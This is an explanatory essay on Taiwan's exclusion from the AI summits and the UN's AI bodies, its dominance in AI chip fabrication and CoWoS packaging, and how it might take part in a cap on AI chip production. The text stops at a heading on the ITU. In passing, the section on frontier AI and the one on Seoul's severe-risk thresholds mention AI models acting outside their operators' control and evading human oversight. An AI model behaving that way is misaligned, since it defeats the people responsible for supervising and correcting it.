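# Taiwan's absence from international AI talks, its AI Basic Act, and how it could join a limit on AI chip production

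## Taiwan's legal status and why a limit on AI chips would need it

Taiwan is an island of about 23 million people off the coast of southeastern China, with its own elected government, army, currency and courts. Its official name is the Republic of China, the state that ruled mainland China until 1949, when it lost a civil war to the Communist Party and moved its government to Taipei. The People's Republic of China, which the Communists founded in Beijing, has never governed Taiwan. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an international limit on producing them would have to cover factories in a place that most governments do not recognise as a state.

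### Who recognises Taipei

Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory and says it therefore cannot have diplomatic relations of its own, which Taiwan's government firmly rejects (Reuters, *Taiwan's 12 remaining diplomatic allies*, 2026). On its *Foreign Affairs* page, the government describes the Republic of China as a sovereign and independent state that runs its own defence and foreign policy.

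Under Beijing's one-China principle, there is one China, Taiwan is part of it, and the People's Republic is its only legal government. Beijing will not keep diplomatic relations with a country that has them with Taipei, so every government has to choose. Most have chosen Beijing, though not all of them endorse the whole principle. The United States, for example, "acknowledges" the Chinese view that Taiwan is part of China without adopting it, but still has no embassy in Taipei.

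In 1969 about 70 countries recognised Taipei as the legitimate government of all China, according to *Taiwan's circle of friends has shrunk to 12 thanks to Beijing pressure* (Aris, 2026). Two years later the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic in Resolution 2758. China has since become the largest trading partner of most countries, which makes recognising Taipei economically costly. Twelve countries, seven of them in Latin America and the Caribbean, recognised Taipei on 5 October 2026, according to *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (Greater Belize Media, 2026). Most of them are small, and none makes leading-edge chips.

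The number of governments that recognise Taipei could still change. Honduras switched recognition to Beijing in 2023, and in June 2026 it assured China that it was not in talks to restore relations with Taipei, according to a Xinhua dispatch in Taiwan Sun's *China responds to clarifications by Honduras on ties with Taiwan region*. But in September Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, received a Honduran congressman and said Taipei was open to all possibilities, as Focus Taiwan reported in *Honduran lawmaker visits Taiwan, meets with FM amid severed ties* (2026). A switch back would matter to Taipei but would do little for an agreement on chips. The other governments that matter to such an agreement are those of countries that design or make the chips, supply the machinery or buy the chips in bulk, and they all recognise Beijing.

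They still deal with Taiwan because they want to trade with it. They keep offices in Taipei that do most of an embassy's work under another name, and they accept Taiwan's passports. According to the Government of Taiwan, 172 countries and territories give its citizens visa-free entry, a visa on arrival or an e-visa.

### The ability to agree and the standing to sign

Taiwan can make and keep international agreements, but most states will not sign a treaty with it as a state. People often take this refusal to mean that Taiwan cannot make or keep agreements, because in ordinary diplomacy the government that can carry out a promise is also the one that signs it.

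The 2026 trade and investment deal shows that the United States was willing to trade tariff concessions for Taiwanese promises without recognising Taiwan's government. Taiwan got its "reciprocal" tariff rate cut to 15%. In return, it committed to up to $250 billion of investment by its companies and up to another $250 billion in credit backed by government guarantees, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a survey of the chip industry by Taiwan's representative in Singapore. These commitments are not in a treaty between the two governments. The deal was signed under the auspices of the American Institute in Taiwan and Taiwan's office in Washington, as the US Department of Commerce records in *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The deal is too recent to show much about whether Taipei will keep its word over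 decades.

Taiwan can act in its own name with the few states that recognise it. It signed a joint statement with Palau, Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands on 2 September 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan pledges closer cooperation with Pacific allies at PIF gathering* (2026). Later that month it launched the World Alliance for Disaster Management, which President Lai Ching-te called the "first intergovernmental organization spearheaded and established by Taiwan in 55 years" (quoted in Huljak's *A table, not a seat*, 2026). Both are evidence that Taiwan's diplomatic institutions work, but neither is strong evidence that it would carry out a demanding obligation, because a pledge of closer cooperation requires little and the new organisation has no record yet.

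Taiwan's legislature can pass the law needed to limit AI chip production, and its ministries can enforce it. The legal difficulty is one of form, because Beijing, and governments anxious not to offend it, would not accept Taiwan as a signatory to the agreement.

### Frontier AI, AI chips and the idea of a cap

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term comes up mostly in discussions of severe risks, such as models helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, or acting outside their operators' control. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, gives Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. A chip cap is an agreed limit on the number or total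 computing power of AI chips that may be produced in a given period, and none is in force.

Some researchers propose limiting AI chip production because chips are the easiest part of AI to count. Anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it, and research ideas spread through papers and people changing jobs. But training and running a frontier model takes large numbers of AI chips, which are made in a few enormous, highly visible factories. A production limit would slow the growth in computing power available to all developers and leave more time for work on safety. Outsiders could also check it more easily than a promise about what a company does with its software.

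A cap on new chips would slow progress at the frontier, perhaps by a lot, but would not stop it, because existing chips would stay in use and better algorithms keep getting more out of the same hardware. According to Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

A limit on the number of chips would affect firms differently from a limit on computing power, because Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips sold but over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. A limit on numbers would also loosen over time as chips improved. Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, and the later model did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. At about six times the price, each chip therefore did about a hundred times as much computation.

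### How much of the supply is in Taiwan

Two stages of making an AI chip matter for a cap. In fabrication, a factory (a "fab") prints circuits onto silicon wafers. The industry labels each generation of this process, or node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. In advanced packaging, a plant joins the finished pieces of silicon to stacks of fast memory so that they work as one unit. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design, dominates both stages.

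A commonly quoted figure is that Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips. *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks*, published by DW in April 2026, repeats this figure and also gives "over 90%" as TSMC's share of the most advanced chips used in AI. The two claims were once nearly the same, but they now differ because TSMC makes some of its AI chips in Arizona.

Measures of factory capacity give lower numbers, mainly because they include older nodes and chips for phones and ordinary computers. The OECD, which lists Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei", counts each fab by location, regardless of who owns it. It found that Taiwan had capacity for 1.55 million wafers a month of advanced logic chips (below 20 nm) in September 2025, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China, all in 8-inch equivalents. The OECD calls its breakdown by chip type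 a rough indicator, and this category is much broader than AI chips, which the OECD places at 5 nm and smaller.

Taiwan has a larger lead at nodes closer to those used for AI chips. The Industrial Technology Research Institute, a research body backed by Taiwan's government, expects the island to have 61% of world capacity at 6 nm and below in 2029, compared with 16% for the United States, 11% for South Korea and 1% for China. Tung, who quotes the forecast, has an interest in Taiwan looking indispensable, but states the forecast's main assumption that every company will build its announced capacity on time. Intel and Samsung have already changed their schedules for some plants in the United States and Europe. Further delays there would raise Taiwan's share.

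None of these figures breaks down AI chips by place of manufacture. The closest is Epoch AI's statement that TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, primarily in Taiwan.

Less than 10% of TSMC's total capacity, and an even smaller share of its advanced output, was outside Taiwan in late 2025, according to Tung. Taiwan's economics ministry estimated in January 2026 that the island would hold about 85% of the company's advanced capacity in 2030 and about 80% in 2036. TrendForce's *TSMC's Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026) cites analysts who expect the overseas share to reach 20% by 2028, but they count older processes as well. The ministry's estimate may already be out of date, because in July TSMC raised its planned American investment from $165 billion to $265 billion, for a total of 12 facilities. The US Department of Commerce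 gave no dates for the four new ones.

Only one of TSMC's Arizona fabs was producing chips in July 2026, on a 4 nm process. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the second was due to receive its equipment in the last quarter of the year and the third in September 2027. The first fab makes Nvidia's Blackwell silicon, but AI chips are now moving from 4 nm to 3 nm. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) put the start of 3 nm production in the second half of 2027 for Arizona and in 2028 for Japan. The company said Taiwan stays ahead because it uses the available land there for its newest process, since a new production line has to work closely with the research teams. Its 2 nm process has been in volume production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung since late 2025.

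The supply of AI chips depends even more on Taiwan for packaging. A Blackwell processor for data centres combines two very large pieces of silicon with eight stacks of memory, using a TSMC method called CoWoS. All of TSMC's CoWoS capacity was in Taiwan in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, so silicon made in Arizona was shipped there for packaging. The packaging company Amkor plans to start production in Arizona in early 2028, and TSMC intends to have its own packaging plant running there before 2029. TSMC is also adding capacity in Taiwan, where its expansion in Chiayi county is creating one of the largest advanced packaging bases in the world, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*.

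Taiwan's share of all chip packaging and testing was lower, at about 48% in 2025, down from more than 55% a few years earlier. But that figure covers every kind of chip, and most chips need nothing like CoWoS. CoWoS is used almost exclusively for AI. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS supply in 2025.

Until about 2028, a cap on AI chip production that left out Taiwan would miss most of the world's AI chips, and it would still miss a large part of them for years after that. A cap on Taiwan alone would push investment towards TSMC's competitors Intel, Samsung and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Intel packages advanced chips in New Mexico, and Google has reportedly booked it to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. Samsung makes chips at advanced nodes in South Korea and Texas, and SMIC is working towards 5 nm without the most advanced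 lithography machines.

### What a missing signature can show

No government of Taiwan has signed a declaration at the AI summits (the intergovernmental meetings held since 2023) or sat in a United Nations body on AI. To judge whether South Korea or Japan would accept a cap on chip production, a foreign ministry can start with the declarations each signed at the summits and what its ministers said there. It has no signed declarations to consult for Taiwan.

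It is tempting to read something into the gap. A planner who worries about Taiwan's dependence on chip exports may take it for reluctance, while one who assumes that Taipei follows Washington may treat it as a formality and count Taiwan as a yes. Neither reading holds up, and a little probability shows why. Let N be the observation that Taiwan has signed nothing. How far N should shift the odds that Taipei would accept a cap depends on one ratio:

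P(N | Taipei would accept) ÷ P(N | Taipei would refuse)

A government that is not part of the talks cannot sign what they produce, whether or not it agrees. The probability of a missing signature is therefore close to 1 in both cases. The ratio of the two probabilities is also close to 1, so the missing signature barely changes the odds that the government agrees.

A missing signature is evidence about a government's willingness to accept limits only if the government could have signed. If, to use invented numbers, a government with a seat at the talks signs such declarations 90% of the time when it is willing to accept limits and 50% of the time when it is not, its signature will be missing 10% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. A missing signature would then multiply the odds that the government is unwilling by five. Taiwan had no seat, so its missing signature is not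 evidence either way.

A government's signature on a summit declaration is weak evidence that it would support a cap on chip production. The declarations are not binding, and none has set such a cap. A minister can endorse safe AI in general and still fight hard for a domestic chip industry. So the planner knows less about Taipei's position than about Seoul's or Tokyo's, but the difference is smaller than the list of signatories suggests.

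Taiwan has strong reasons both to resist and to accept a limit on AI chip production. Its economy grew by nearly 9% in 2025 on the strength of AI demand, according to DW, and high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The government therefore has a strong reason to resist a limit. But Taiwan also depends on the United States for its security, which would be a strong reason to accept one if Washington asked. These interests allow only a guess at the government's position. Better evidence has to come from choices Taipei was free to make, such as the text of its AI law, in force since 14 January 2026, and the catch limits it has accepted for its fishing fleet.

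## How the AI summits leave Taiwan out

The AI summits have no charter, members or permanent secretariat, so Taiwan has no organization to apply to join. Britain hosted the first summit in 2023, and other governments have hosted the later ones. Each host decides whom to invite and asks only the invited governments to endorse the summit's declaration.

### How a government gets in

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, finds no agreed criteria for taking part. The host decides, which is quick but can be inconsistent and look like favouritism. The memo proposes a core group of countries that would qualify on grounds such as AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, expert talent and regulation. Its examples don't include chip manufacturing. Taiwan could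 make a case on talent and, since January 2026, on regulation, but because the group is for countries, someone would still have to decide whether Taiwan counts as one.

In December 2024 a Foreign Office minister, Baroness Chapman, told Lord Alton, a member of the House of Lords, that Britain supports Taiwan's participation as a member where statehood is not a prerequisite, and as an observer or guest where it is. This policy ought to help Taiwan join the AI summits, which have no rule requiring participants to be states. But Alton had also asked whether Britain would support Taiwan's participation in future AI summits, and Chapman replied that attendance was "a matter for each event's host country" (Alton, 2024). Britain had by then hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second. A ministerial answer from June 2026 repeats the general policy, but for "international organisations", a term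 that does not clearly cover a series of summits (UK Parliament, 2026).

### Bletchley Park, 2023

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British government planned to limit it to around 100 participants, according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

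The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes no Taiwanese ministry, university or company. It does include China's government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. It also includes Nvidia, Arm and Samsung, but not TSMC.

Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows that a minister who was asked in a parliamentary question for both the invitation list and the attendance list pointed only to the attendance list, which cannot show whom Britain invited. Even the lack of any record of an invitation would not prove that Britain did not invite Taiwan, because London could have approached Taipei privately.

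Britain probably never invited Taiwan's government. The best evidence is that Velasco and colleagues name the 28 participants that Britain invited at ministerial level (27 countries and the European Union), and Taiwan is not among them. But they also describe these 28 as the declaration's signatories and leave out New Zealand, which is on the official attendance list, so they may have worked back from the signatures. There appears to be no public record that Taipei asked for a place, or that Britain considered the idea or turned it down.

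The two governments were in contact. In June 2023 Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, visited London at the invitation of Britain's trade commissioner for Asia-Pacific. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) reported that the subjects included trust in AI and that Tang met Paul Scully, a junior minister in the department that went on to run the summit. Scully later told Parliament about the limit of 100 participants.

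More than 160 members of the United Nations were also absent from Bletchley. But Rwanda, Kenya and the Philippines all signed the declaration, so Britain evidently considered more than whether a country builds frontier models. It could have found a reason to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips.

### Why Britain invited China

The invitation to China was controversial in Britain. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to reconsider it and work with allies instead. Sunak replied in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks if it excluded a leading AI nation, The Independent reported.

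GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* summarises a discussion organised by an AI governance research centre. Several participants thought the summit might be a brief opportunity to include China, because forums such as the OECD and the G7 were likely to leave it out and China would be more inclined to reject principles that Western states had begun to write without it. One participant disagreed with inviting China.

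These are good arguments for including China, but they don't justify leaving Taiwan out. They did make Chinese attendance one of the summit's main aims, and Britain could not count on it. Two days before the summit opened, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) said that China had accepted the invitation but had apparently left itself room to withdraw at the last minute. Britain therefore had a strong reason not to seat a Taiwanese minister alongside China's delegation. This is an inference from Britain's incentives, as there is no evidence that Beijing made Taiwan's absence a condition of attending. China does sit alongside Taiwan in APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, where Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei".

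The second day of the summit suggests that China's attendance does not fully explain Taiwan's absence. Britain held a smaller meeting that day for governments it called "like-minded" and did not list China as a participant, although China said afterwards that its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, had attended (The Japan Times, 2023). The governments at this meeting came from the first day's list, so Taiwan was absent again.

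### The comparison with Scotland

Scotland has its own government and parliament within the United Kingdom, and Britain left it out of Bletchley as well. The Scottish government had asked for a place, along with the other devolved administrations, according to FutureScot's *Innovation minister laments Scotland's exclusion from AI Safety Summit*. The Scottish innovation minister, Richard Lochhead, noted in a letter published in part by The Herald that Wales and Northern Ireland were also left out. When Scottish National Party MPs complained in the House of Commons, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, replied that AI was not a devolved matter and that she and the prime minister had represented the people of Scotland, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit Debate* (2023).

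A preference for inviting national governments was enough to keep Scotland out, although no foreign power had objected to it. The same preference would have kept Taiwan out without any pressure from Beijing.

Donelan's reason does not apply to Taiwan, though. The British government makes AI law for Scotland and could make commitments on its behalf, but no government at Bletchley makes law for Taiwan or could have made a promise about the factories there. Beijing claims to represent the island, but Britain does not treat Resolution 2758 as settling the point. In another answer to Alton, Chapman said that the resolution "did not make a determination over the status of Taiwan".

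A rule admitting only national governments explains why both Scotland and Taiwan were absent, but it excludes them for different reasons. Scotland is part of a state that attended. Taiwan governs itself, but Britain does not recognise it as a state, largely because Beijing objects. China's objections can therefore keep Taiwan out even if no Chinese diplomat mentions the summit. The rule had exceptions, since the European Union signed the declaration and the United Nations and the OECD attended.

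### Seoul, 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They reused Bletchley's invitation list and again invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The UK government's official list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists 20 governments, including China's but not Taiwan's.

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's main ministerial text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. A smaller group signed a separate leaders' declaration.

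Eight of the 27 countries are missing from the official list of participants, so the list is an unreliable record of who was involved. Mexico, one of the eight, had not signed at Bletchley, so the hosts were willing to add governments. As with Bletchley, there appears to be no public record that the hosts invited Taiwan or turned it away.

South Korea had given Taiwan a smaller role at another meeting two months earlier. On 18 March, at the organisers' invitation, Tang spoke about AI in a pre-recorded video at the Summit for Democracy in Seoul (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Minister Tang was Invited to Deliver a Speech*). Beijing protested (Taipei Times, 2024). Since even a video drew a protest, South Korea could expect a stronger one if a Taiwanese minister came to a meeting that China was due to attend.

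### Paris, 2025

France invited far more governments. More than 100 countries sent representatives to Paris in February 2025, and 60 of them signed the final statement, according to an opinion article in Taipei Times (2025). Tang gives the number of signatories as 61. China signed, while the United States and Britain refused. Lack of space is a weak explanation for Taiwan's absence from Paris, since more than half the world's governments attended, though it could help explain Taiwan's absence from Bletchley.

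Tang attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to a text Tang wrote about two weeks later on SayIt, an archive of Tang's speeches and writing. Tang had left the digital ministry in May 2024 and did not mention attending on the government's behalf. The visit shows that a well-known figure from Taiwan could get in, but not that France invited Taiwan's government. It is unclear whether any serving Taiwanese official took part in the summit or its side events.

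Taiwan lost less by not signing the Paris statement than it had at the earlier summits. According to the Taipei Times article, the 799-word statement was vague and dealt more with economic opportunities than with safety.

### New Delhi, 2026

Taiwan's presence is easiest to document at the fourth summit, which India held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Mumin Chen, who heads Taiwan's representative office in India, told an Indian news agency on the sidelines that four experts were coming to attend the summit, "serve as panellists and join all the discussions" (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

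Focus Taiwan's *Taiwanese experts see model for 'sovereign AI' development in India* (2026) names three experts from Taiwan who attended. Liu Ching-yi is a professor at National Taiwan University and vice chair of the Taiwan AI Center of Excellence. Chen Ling-jyh runs the Taiwan AI Academy. Hsia Yun is a researcher at the National Institute of Cyber Security, a public body under the digital ministry.

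Chen called the group a "Taiwanese delegation", but he described its members as experts and panellists. They could speak in the discussions and meet other participants, which is more than Taiwan is known to have had at Bletchley or Seoul. However, panellists do not hold government seats and cannot endorse a declaration for Taiwan. Hsia told Focus Taiwan that she hoped Taiwan could "participate more deeply in discussions on AI governance". Chen did not say who had invited the experts, or whether India had considered inviting Taiwan's government.

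Nachiappan's *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* says India used the summit to move the discussion away from safety and towards development and access to AI. He wrote on 23 February that the leaders' declaration had not yet been finalised and released, so he does not give the number of endorsements or establish whether China signed.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Taiwan's status there is not known. Velasco and colleagues recommend neutral venues because the major AI powers are more likely to attend. But a neutral host that wants both the United States and China to attend has much the same reason to avoid a dispute over Taiwan as Britain had.

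### What Taiwan misses without a seat

Before the Bletchley summit, Sunak proposed that the countries and organisations attending nominate a global panel of experts to report on the state of AI science. This led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of its advisory panel, but Taiwan has no nominee. Taiwanese scientists can still contribute as individuals, because independent experts write the report.

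Taiwan is also outside the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Ten countries and the European Union agreed at Seoul to link their institutes, aiming for "an international network among key partners" (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). China did not join them and later formed its own counterpart, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls CnAISDA. The hosts' wish to keep China in the talks therefore cannot explain Taiwan's absence from the network. A likelier explanation is that the network grew out of the Seoul summit, where Taiwan had no seat.

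The network may be easier for Taiwan to join than the summits, because its work is technical and China is not a member. Taiwanese officials already deal with some of the British organisations in the field. In March 2024 they discussed AI testing methods with the National Physical Laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute and the British Standards Institution, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024). But existing members would have to agree to work officially with a Taiwanese government body, and none is known to have proposed doing so.

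Governments at the summits also have to take a position on severe risks. The ministers who endorsed the Seoul statement agreed to work together on thresholds for these risks, including AI that helps people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. MLex reports that the risks also include models that develop ways to evade human oversight. The agreement gave each of the 27 governments a reason to decide how much danger from a model it would accept. No one at the summits asked Taipei to decide this, and neither have the United Nations bodies that work on AI.

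## How United Nations rules keep Taiwan out of its AI work

In August 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Taiwan's government has no place in either. The host of each AI summit decides whether to invite Taiwan, but UN officials have a standing practice of excluding it, which they trace to a 1971 General Assembly resolution.

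### Resolution 2758

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758 on 25 October 1971 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions, according to *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (Thant, 1971), which reproduces the text. The resolution restored "all its rights" to the People's Republic of China and recognised its representatives as China's only legitimate representatives at the UN. It also expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek" from the UN and "all the organizations related to it". Chiang was president of the Republic of China, whose government had held China's seat since 1945.

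The resolution does not mention Taiwan or the Republic of China by name. Governments have argued ever since about what the Assembly decided for Taiwan.

### What the Assembly decided

Beijing holds that the Assembly settled who represents "the whole of China, including Taiwan". *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes Beijing's best argument, which is that two governments claimed the UN's one Chinese seat. Chiang's government also claimed to be the government of all China, so the Assembly was choosing between rivals for the same country. Naming the Republic of China or Taiwan in the resolution would have implied that a second entity had a claim to representation. The ministry adds that a US-backed draft, which would have given Beijing the seat but let Taipei stay, lapsed once Resolution 2758 passed.

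This explains well why Taipei lost China's seat, but it proves less about Taiwan itself. The US-backed draft never came to a vote, so the Assembly did not reject it. The ministry also argues that Taiwan cannot send representatives because it is part of China, but the resolution does not contain that premise.

Taipei's foreign ministry replies that the Assembly decided only who holds China's seat. In a statement covered by 張 (2026), in *2758號決議隻字未提台灣! 外交部籲聯合國勿配合中國消滅中華民國*, the ministry argued that the resolution neither made Taiwan part of China nor authorised Beijing to represent the island. The ministry says its view is shared by governments or parliaments in the United States, Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada and the European Union, among others. In January 2020 an American diplomat, Courtney Nemroff, rejected the view that because of the resolution "the UN must consider Taiwan to be a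 province of China".

Nemroff's remark appears in *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 to Limit Taiwan's Access* (Drun and Glaser, 2022), a study paid for partly by Taiwan's foreign ministry. The study's best evidence for Taipei's reading is a comment by Zhou Enlai, then China's premier, that if the resolution passed, "the status of Taiwan is not yet decided". That is hard to reconcile with Beijing's present claim that the resolution settled the matter "once and for all".

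The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, has largely taken Beijing's side, though it has wavered. In 2007 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon called Taiwan a province of China. After the United States and its allies protested, he conceded that he had gone too far, and the UN's lawyers agreed to drop the phrase. But a memorandum in the UN's legal yearbook for 2010 stated that the organisation had considered Taiwan "for all purposes to be an integral part" of the People's Republic since Resolution 2758. By May 2024 a spokesperson was again referring to "our standing on Taiwan as a province of China" (Wu and Lin, 2024, *Taiwan and the Myth of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758*).

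Taipei's reading fits the text better, but UN staff follow the Secretariat's lawyers. Only the member states can overrule those lawyers, for example by having the General Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. Even if they did, Taiwan would still have to apply for a seat as a new member. That requires a recommendation from the Security Council, where China has a veto, and then a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly.

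### Membership, observers and names

Taiwan applied for full membership in 2007. The UN turned it down, and its lawyers cited Resolution 2758.

Observer status is easier to get, because an observer can attend and speak without voting. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting that governs the World Health Organization (WHO), as an observer from 2009 to 2016. Beijing tolerated this while Taiwan had a president from the Kuomintang, which accepts that there is one China but disputes which government represents it. The invitations stopped after Tsai Ing-wen, of the Democratic Progressive Party, took office in May 2016 without endorsing that position. In May 2026 the Assembly's president left a proposal from Taiwan's allies off the agenda, which kept Taiwan out for a tenth year, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA* (2026).

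Drun and Glaser report that the WHO barred Taiwanese experts from some technical meetings even when Taiwan was an observer. A leaked 2005 agreement between the WHO and China lets Beijing veto Taiwanese health experts' attendance at such meetings. It is not known whether other UN agencies have signed similar agreements.

UN documents usually call the island "Taiwan, Province of China". This wording also affects non-governmental organisations, which need accreditation to take part in much of the UN's work. China has blocked groups whose websites or documents list Taiwan without "Province of China", and most give in and add it. A Taiwanese AI safety organisation that wanted accreditation would probably have to describe Taiwan as a Chinese province.

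### Passports at the door

People from Taiwan can also have trouble entering UN headquarters. When a reporter asked in 2023 about Taiwanese passport holders who could not take a tour, UN spokesperson Stéphane Dujarric replied that the building was open to people with identification from member states, according to The China Project's *Is China running the UN?* (2023).

In June 2017, guards at the UN in Geneva refused to let a Taiwanese professor, Liuhuang Li-chuan, and her students into a public gallery. The professor says staff showed her guidelines under which a Taiwanese passport was acceptable only with a travel permit that Beijing issues to residents of Taiwan. In October 2018, a Taiwanese reporter showed both documents when she tried to join a guided tour at the UN in New York, but staff told her to bring a passport from the People's Republic, Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported. People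 from Taiwan generally cannot get one. Taipei's foreign ministry protested to the UN.

Journalists face the same obstacle. CPJ's *U.N. urged to examine accreditation policy* (2007) describes a rule requiring reporters to hold a current passport from a state the General Assembly recognises. In 2023 the UN accredited two Taiwanese reporters to cover the World Health Assembly, then turned them away because of their passports.

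The UN applies its passport rule inconsistently. It accepts passports from Kosovo, which is also not a member, according to Verfassungsblog's *Taiwan and the Myth of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2023). Officials can therefore choose to make exceptions.

### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

The UN's current AI work began with the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that advised Secretary-General António Guterres in 2023 and 2024. Its members served as individuals, so no government had a seat. The body recommended an international scientific panel on AI.

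Member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, a digital policy agreement that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. They committed to creating the panel and starting the Global Dialogue. Taiwan's exclusion mattered more at this stage, because governments negotiated the text and Taipei had no vote. Its diplomatic allies could have raised its concerns but could not have made commitments for it.

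### Could a Taiwanese scientist join the panel?

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Its annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel cannot recommend a chip cap. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the first panel, whose term began in February 2026.

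These rules do not require a member to be a citizen of a UN member state, so a Taiwanese scientist could be eligible, but would face three difficulties.

The rules allow no more than two members of the same nationality. Because the Secretariat treats Taiwan as part of China, it might count a Taiwanese applicant as Chinese. The applicant would then compete with every AI scientist in China for two places. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* repeats the limit but does not explain how it would apply to someone from Taiwan.

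The Secretary-General must also give "due consideration" to nominations from member states, and Taiwan cannot make one. An ally such as Paraguay or Palau could nominate someone from Taiwan, since the rules do not restrict governments to nominating their own citizens.

The last difficulty is the Assembly vote, where Beijing could campaign against the whole list or press Guterres beforehand to drop the name. American support might not be enough to save it. The Assembly appointed the first panel even though the United States objected, partly because of what its representative called the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it, according to the Inquirer.

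A Taiwanese scientist with a second passport, such as an American one, would avoid most of these obstacles. But panel members do not represent governments, so even a successful candidate would not speak for Taipei.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva and New York

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told the meeting that it "gives every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of over 1,000 other organisations. Taiwan's digital ministry issued its own risk framework in Taipei on the second day of the meeting.

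The United Nations' registration rules closed the meeting to Taiwan's government, but perhaps not to its companies and universities. According to the registration page, governments had to register as member states and send a formal diplomatic note listing their delegation, which Taipei could not do. A company, university or non-governmental group needed only a letter from its head or the relevant department, which TSMC or National Taiwan University could have written.

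Each participant also had to upload a passport or national identity document, and the organisers reviewed every registration. The page did not list which governments' passports they would accept. The meeting was in a commercial conference centre, so the rule about UN premises may not have applied.

The organisers are not publicly known to have refused any Taiwanese participant in Geneva. This is weak evidence that Taiwanese people could take part, because perhaps none applied, and anyone turned away may have kept quiet about it. The documented refusals all come from other parts of the UN's work, such as health, human rights and guided tours.

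The second session is due in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology that usually meets in May. If the session takes place at UN headquarters, Taiwanese participants will probably find it harder to attend than the first, because the passport rule clearly applies there.

The second session, in New York, also matters more for policy because its two co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Taiwan has no part in these consultations, although they may shape what other governments later expect of it. For now, Taiwan loses less from its exclusion because the panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI and neither can bind anyone.

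### The International Telecommunication Union

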